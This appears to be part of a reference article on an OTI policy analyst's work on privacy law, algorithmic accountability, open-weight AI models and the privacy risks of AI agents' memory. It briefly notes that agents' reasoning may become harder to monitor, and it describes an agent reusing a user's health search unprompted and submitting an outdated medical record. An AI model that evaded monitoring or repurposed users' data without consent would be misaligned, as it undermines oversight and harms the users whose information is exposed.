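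Congress has also moved toward new rules. On 2 December 2025 Trivedi reposted an OTI thread about nearly 20 child-safety bills before a House committee, which appears to be his latest public contribution on the subject. By April 2026 the App Store Accountability Act had cleared that committee (Truth on the Market, *A Cure Worse Than the Scroll*, 2026). On 29 June the House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It left out a "duty of care" for online platforms that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). The next day, McGrady reported in *Little Agreement on AV Bills as U.S. House Advances KIDS Act* (2026) that Republicans, who control both chambers, couldn't agree on how federal law should handle age verification.

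## AI accountability and what AI agents remember

Trivedi also thought AI regulation should start with the federal privacy law he wanted. In May 2024 he told the Senate that a common standard for privacy and data security was "foundational to ethically and effectively regulating AI development." He reasoned that many AI models learn from huge data sets, so companies racing to build them gather more data and have more to protect. He thought distrust was hurting the industry too, and cited a Cisco survey in which 60 percent of consumers worldwide said organizations' use of AI had already eroded their trust.

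Others had made the argument before Trivedi. Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, called comprehensive privacy legislation a starting point for AI policy. Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also thought policymakers would have to learn much more about AI systems before they could address the biggest questions.

"Foundational" is about the right word for privacy law. Such a law could stop a hospital's software supplier from training a model on patients' messages, but it would do little about a model that learned only from textbooks and still gave dangerous medical advice.

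### Algorithmic accountability

Algorithmic accountability is the principle that whoever deploys an algorithm should have ways to check that it works as intended and to find and correct any harm it does. The Open Technology Institute's *Driving Digital Equity* (2024) dates OTI's research on accountable AI to 2021, before Trivedi arrived. Trivedi has also argued for algorithmic accountability. New America lists a news item in which he discussed the importance of federal privacy legislation and "algorithmic accountability mechanisms," though the item's one-line summary doesn't name any specific mechanisms.

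APRA, the 2024 draft privacy law Trivedi supported, would have required large companies to test high-risk algorithms regularly for unequal effects on legally protected groups, according to *Modernizing U.S. Commercial Privacy Standards for a Digital Economy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It would also have let people opt out of algorithmic decisions about matters such as housing and jobs. For example, a large company that sold landlords software for scoring tenants would have had to check whether the software rejected Black applicants at a higher rate, and an applicant could have asked for a decision made without it. In the hearing transcript that Hendrix published, Trivedi counted the bill's online civil rights protections among its essential elements.

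He had touched on the subject two months earlier in a filing to NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency. Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, called it crucial that people can contest AI decisions. Contesting a decision can require some knowledge of a model's methods, criteria, code and data, since a rejected tenant can hardly challenge a score without knowing what went into it.

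The two also wanted one set of baseline rules for all foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), though they thought it might be too early for highly prescriptive regulation. *Algorithmic Accountability* (2018) had recommended nearly the opposite approach, in which existing regulators would target specific harms in their own sectors. Sector regulators know their industries better, but a general-purpose model can be used in all of those industries at once.

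### The case for open AI models

The filing was mainly about open AI models. The developer of an open model typically publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that other people can run and modify it on their own computers. Trivedi co-wrote both of OTI's main documents on the subject with Nat Meysenburg, an OTI technologist, so the arguments in them are his as well as OTI's.

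Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024), in *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, treated openness as a spectrum with five features: open code, open licenses, information about what went into the model, information about how people might misuse it, and common standards that let users switch between models. They expected open models to bring many of the benefits of open-source software. For example, when Linus Torvalds released Linux in 1991, nobody could have predicted that it would run billions of phones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Apple had already used open models from the French company Mistral to find a faster way to train more accurate models. Outside experts can also test an open model's security in ways that a company might not allow on its own service.

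They conceded that openness wouldn't explain how a model reaches its answers or reduce a few large companies' control over chips and cloud computing.

They asked regulators to focus on marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models or public information. Someone who wants to fake a photograph of a politician can use a closed image generator or Photoshop, so an open generator may not change much. They made an exception for computer-generated child sexual abuse material, where researchers had evidence that open models were making a grave problem worse.

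Center for AI Policy's *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) took the opposite position in the same inquiry, recommending that the weights of high-risk models not become widely available. Much of this disagreement is about timing. Trivedi and Meysenburg wanted precise evidence of harm before any restriction, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so evidence found after a model's release comes too late to contain it. However, restricting models based on predicted harm would sometimes block useful models that would never have hurt anyone. NTIA decided against restrictions for the time being and called for more monitoring. Trivedi welcomed the agency's broad approach in Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024).

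This time his position suited his former employer, Meta, which was releasing its Llama models openly. The November report quotes Mark Zuckerberg in support of open-source AI. Trivedi and Meysenburg also opposed broad liability for developers when other people misuse their models. That is in tension with accountability, because the person who misuses an open model can be much harder to find than the company that made it.

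Some of OTI's positions on AI are not Trivedi's own. Coral, who then led OTI, wrote New America's *A Digital Equity Agenda for Democracy* (2024), which cautioned against letting rivalry with China drive technology policy. In his quoted contribution, Trivedi warned about surveillance and threats to encryption.

### Catastrophic risk

The NTIA inquiry was about "dual-use" models, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined partly by their potential to help people make biological weapons or to evade human control. Trivedi and Meysenburg discussed neither danger in their filing. They warned that loose talk of "safety" could become a "bogeyman" and lead lawmakers to overstate the risks of openness.

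They also opposed using the computing power used to train a model as the main measure of its risk. A fixed threshold misses dangerous models that need less computing power, and a malicious developer can stay just below it. These objections concern how people argue about risk and regulate it, so they don't show how likely Trivedi thinks a catastrophe is.

His 2025 paper on AI agents briefly raises a concern related to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It warns that agents' written reasoning may become harder to monitor as developers train the agents for results.

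### How an agent uses memory

Trivedi wrote New America's *AI Agents and Memory* with Matt Steinberg, a policy fellow at OTI. The paper begins with the difference between a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that could renew someone's driver's license. The agent might have to fill out the application, schedule a test and request a fee waiver, which would require the person's calendar, medical records and bank statements.

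A large language model interprets the request. Software called an orchestrator divides the work into steps and chooses a tool for each one, such as a calendar or an email account. The agent logs in to these tools with temporary credentials and carries information from one step to the next.

Developers once had to build a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, gives them a common way to connect the two. A calendar company can set up an MCP server that lists available actions, such as finding a free hour or adding an appointment, and any compatible AI application can read the list and request those actions. Steinberg and Trivedi compare MCP to a USB-C plug.

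Agent memory is the information about a user that an agent keeps and reuses across sessions and services. An agent booking a doctor's appointment, for example, might already have data from the user's calendar showing that she prefers mornings, from a navigation app showing that she takes the bus, and from a health app showing who insures her.

### The physical therapy request

In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an agent to find a physical therapist. Later, while the person is applying for disability accommodations, the agent brings up the search unprompted and uses it to recommend insurance coverage. The person never told the agent to combine this information, which was spread across scheduling, mapping and health care tools.

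Many people would welcome the help, but the therapy might have been for a sprained ankle that healed long ago, or the user might not want an insurer to know about it. Steinberg and Trivedi describe a worse outcome in their license example, where the agent submits an outdated medical record and the user loses benefits without learning why.

They argue that this kind of reuse puts three principles of privacy law under strain:

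- **Consent.** The user agreed to a search for a therapist, not to the use of that search in a disability application. Trivedi already thought consent was broken on websites, where people at least know which site they are visiting. A single request to an agent can set off actions at dozens of services the user never sees.
- **Purpose limitation.** Under laws such as Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, organizations may use data only for specific purposes that they define in advance. Here the purpose was finding a therapist. A company could define it as "assisting the user," which would cover the insurance advice too, but would also cover nearly everything else.
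- **Data minimization.** A weather app needs very little data. An assistant that helps with anything could find a use for almost any fact about its user, and nobody can tell beforehand which ones it will need.

Trivedi's Senate testimony left open how broadly a company may describe its own product, and "general assistant" is about as broad as a description can be. That makes the rule he has argued for most often hardest to apply to the products in his latest writing.

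Agents can also work out things users never told them. One might infer an illness from a calendar entry and pass it to an unrelated service, or notice that its user spends more impulsively in busy weeks, which a retailer would pay to know. The paper also warns that a weakness in one connected service can expose information from the others, and that encryption doesn't protect a message from an agent that has to read it.

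Steinberg and Trivedi think existing law covers AI agents, and they call it the starting point for oversight. They worry that nobody will be able to tell who controls data once services share it automatically.

### What MCP does and doesn't do

The paper attributes too much of this to MCP, which doesn't store memories itself, when it describes the protocol as making memory "distributed, persistent, and interoperable." In *MCP Co-Creator on the Next Wave of LLM Innovation*, an interview from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, one of MCP's creators called it "a very boring specification" that just defines how an AI application and an integration communicate. The application stores the memory or sends it to a separate memory service that a developer has connected.

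Even without MCP, the assistant in the therapy example could save the first request and reuse it in the disability application. The protocol makes it easier to add the calendar, the map and the health records.

The legal problem is more manageable than Steinberg and Trivedi suggest, because one company usually runs the assistant and decides what it saves and for how long. Privacy law can place duties on that company, whereas regulators would struggle to find anyone to hold responsible if memory were held in a layer between services. Data that the assistant sends to other services is harder to follow, and those services may keep their own copies.

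The paper also states that MCP "lacks a standardized method for authenticating agents or delegating access" to outside services. The claim about delegating access was out of date. Since March 2025, the MCP specification had included an authorization framework built on OAuth, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. OAuth lets a user approve an application's access to a service without handing over a password, and the service can limit what the application may do. But the framework was optional, and it didn't show which agent was acting or whether that agent should be trusted. The paper's claim about authenticating agents is therefore better supported, and the paper mentions a proposal for "Know-Your-Agent" checks modeled on the ones banks run on their customers.

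### Lock-in and memory portability

Memory also affects competition. Steinberg and Trivedi expect AI models to become similar in quality, so that companies will compete more on the information their agents have stored about each user. Someone who has used one assistant for two years may have given it her children's allergies, her doctors' names and examples of how she writes to her boss. A rival's model might be just as good, but she would have to provide all of this again. The first assistant also becomes more helpful as she uses it, which makes her less willing to switch.

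Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Protocols and Power*, had called this a "context flywheel" a few months earlier. They were more hopeful about MCP, which they thought could keep AI markets open by letting data move between applications rather than stay with the company that first collected it. Steinberg and Trivedi agreed that it could help, but pointed out that companies were already restricting access to their services and giving their own agents better connections, which makes an open protocol less useful.

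They therefore want memory portability, which would let users move what an agent has stored about them to another provider. This builds on Trivedi's 2024 report, which called for standards that let people switch between models. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, goes further and proposes a "Human Context Protocol." Each person would control a single memory that works across many tools and could let a service use a narrow part of it for a limited purpose.

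Portability conflicts with minimization. A complete, well-organized memory is the most useful to transfer, but it also does the most damage if it is lost or given to a careless company. It also contains other people's information, including those children's allergies. The paper proposes encrypting transfers, letting users grant and withdraw permission by topic, and accrediting the third parties that receive the data. These measures would help with security, but they don't settle how much an agent should remember in the first place.

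### Recommendations

Steinberg and Trivedi put portability last among their recommendations because moving a memory does little good if users can't see what is in it or if it isn't secure.

1. **Protections for users.** Companies would explain in plain language what an agent will access, and provide dashboards where users can see, edit and delete what it remembers. By default, they would keep sensitive memories, such as health and financial ones, only for a limited time. They would also offer "memory-free" modes in settings such as health care and government services. Developers and government agencies would update consent rules for tasks that involve many services.
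2. **Safeguards in the infrastructure.** Companies would separate memories by user, session and tool, label data with its purpose and check the label at each use, and keep signed logs of what agents do. Federal agencies would develop baseline standards for MCP and rules against shutting out other companies' services.
3. **Long-term fairness and inclusion.** Users could take their memory elsewhere. They could also get explanations of important decisions, dispute them and have them overridden, much as Trivedi had wanted for AI decisions in 2024.

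The dashboards are hard to reconcile with his testimony to senators that website visitors bore an "unrealistic responsibility" for working out who was tracking them. An agent may store thousands of details, some of them inferred, and few people will review them. A dashboard is useful mainly to someone who already suspects a mistake, like the person with the outdated medical record.

Default limits are a better answer because they work when the user does nothing. If health memories expired after three months, the search for a therapist wouldn't come up in a disability application six months later. It would still come up in an application the following week, or in a later one if the company had filed the search under "maps" instead of "health." Users could also opt in to longer storage, and most would probably agree if the agent said it could help them better that way.

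Purpose labels come closest to what Trivedi asked of Congress. If a search were labeled "find a therapist," the agent would have to stop before using that search for anything else, even if the user had never opened a dashboard. But Steinberg and Trivedi present the labels as a priority for companies, and they admit that platforms may resist. They don't call for the federal privacy law that Trivedi had described as foundational eighteen months earlier, which could have made such a limit mandatory.

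### Since the paper

The paper objected that no independent body governed protocols like MCP. In December 2025, a month after it came out, Anthropic handed MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, so no single AI company now owns the standard. The foundation can change how applications and tools communicate, but it can't control what an assistant's owner chooses to store.

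Agents are also far more capable now than the paper's examples suggest. Steinberg and Trivedi described them as brittle and slow, more like "high-maintenance interns" than autopilots, and cited an OpenAI employee's account of an agent that took an hour to order cupcakes. By late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Steinberg and Trivedi warned that human oversight gives a false sense of safety when a system moves too fast or can't explain itself, yet they still called for it in critical sectors in their conclusion. The more steps an agent takes on its own, the less likely its user is to notice an old search for a physical therapist among them.
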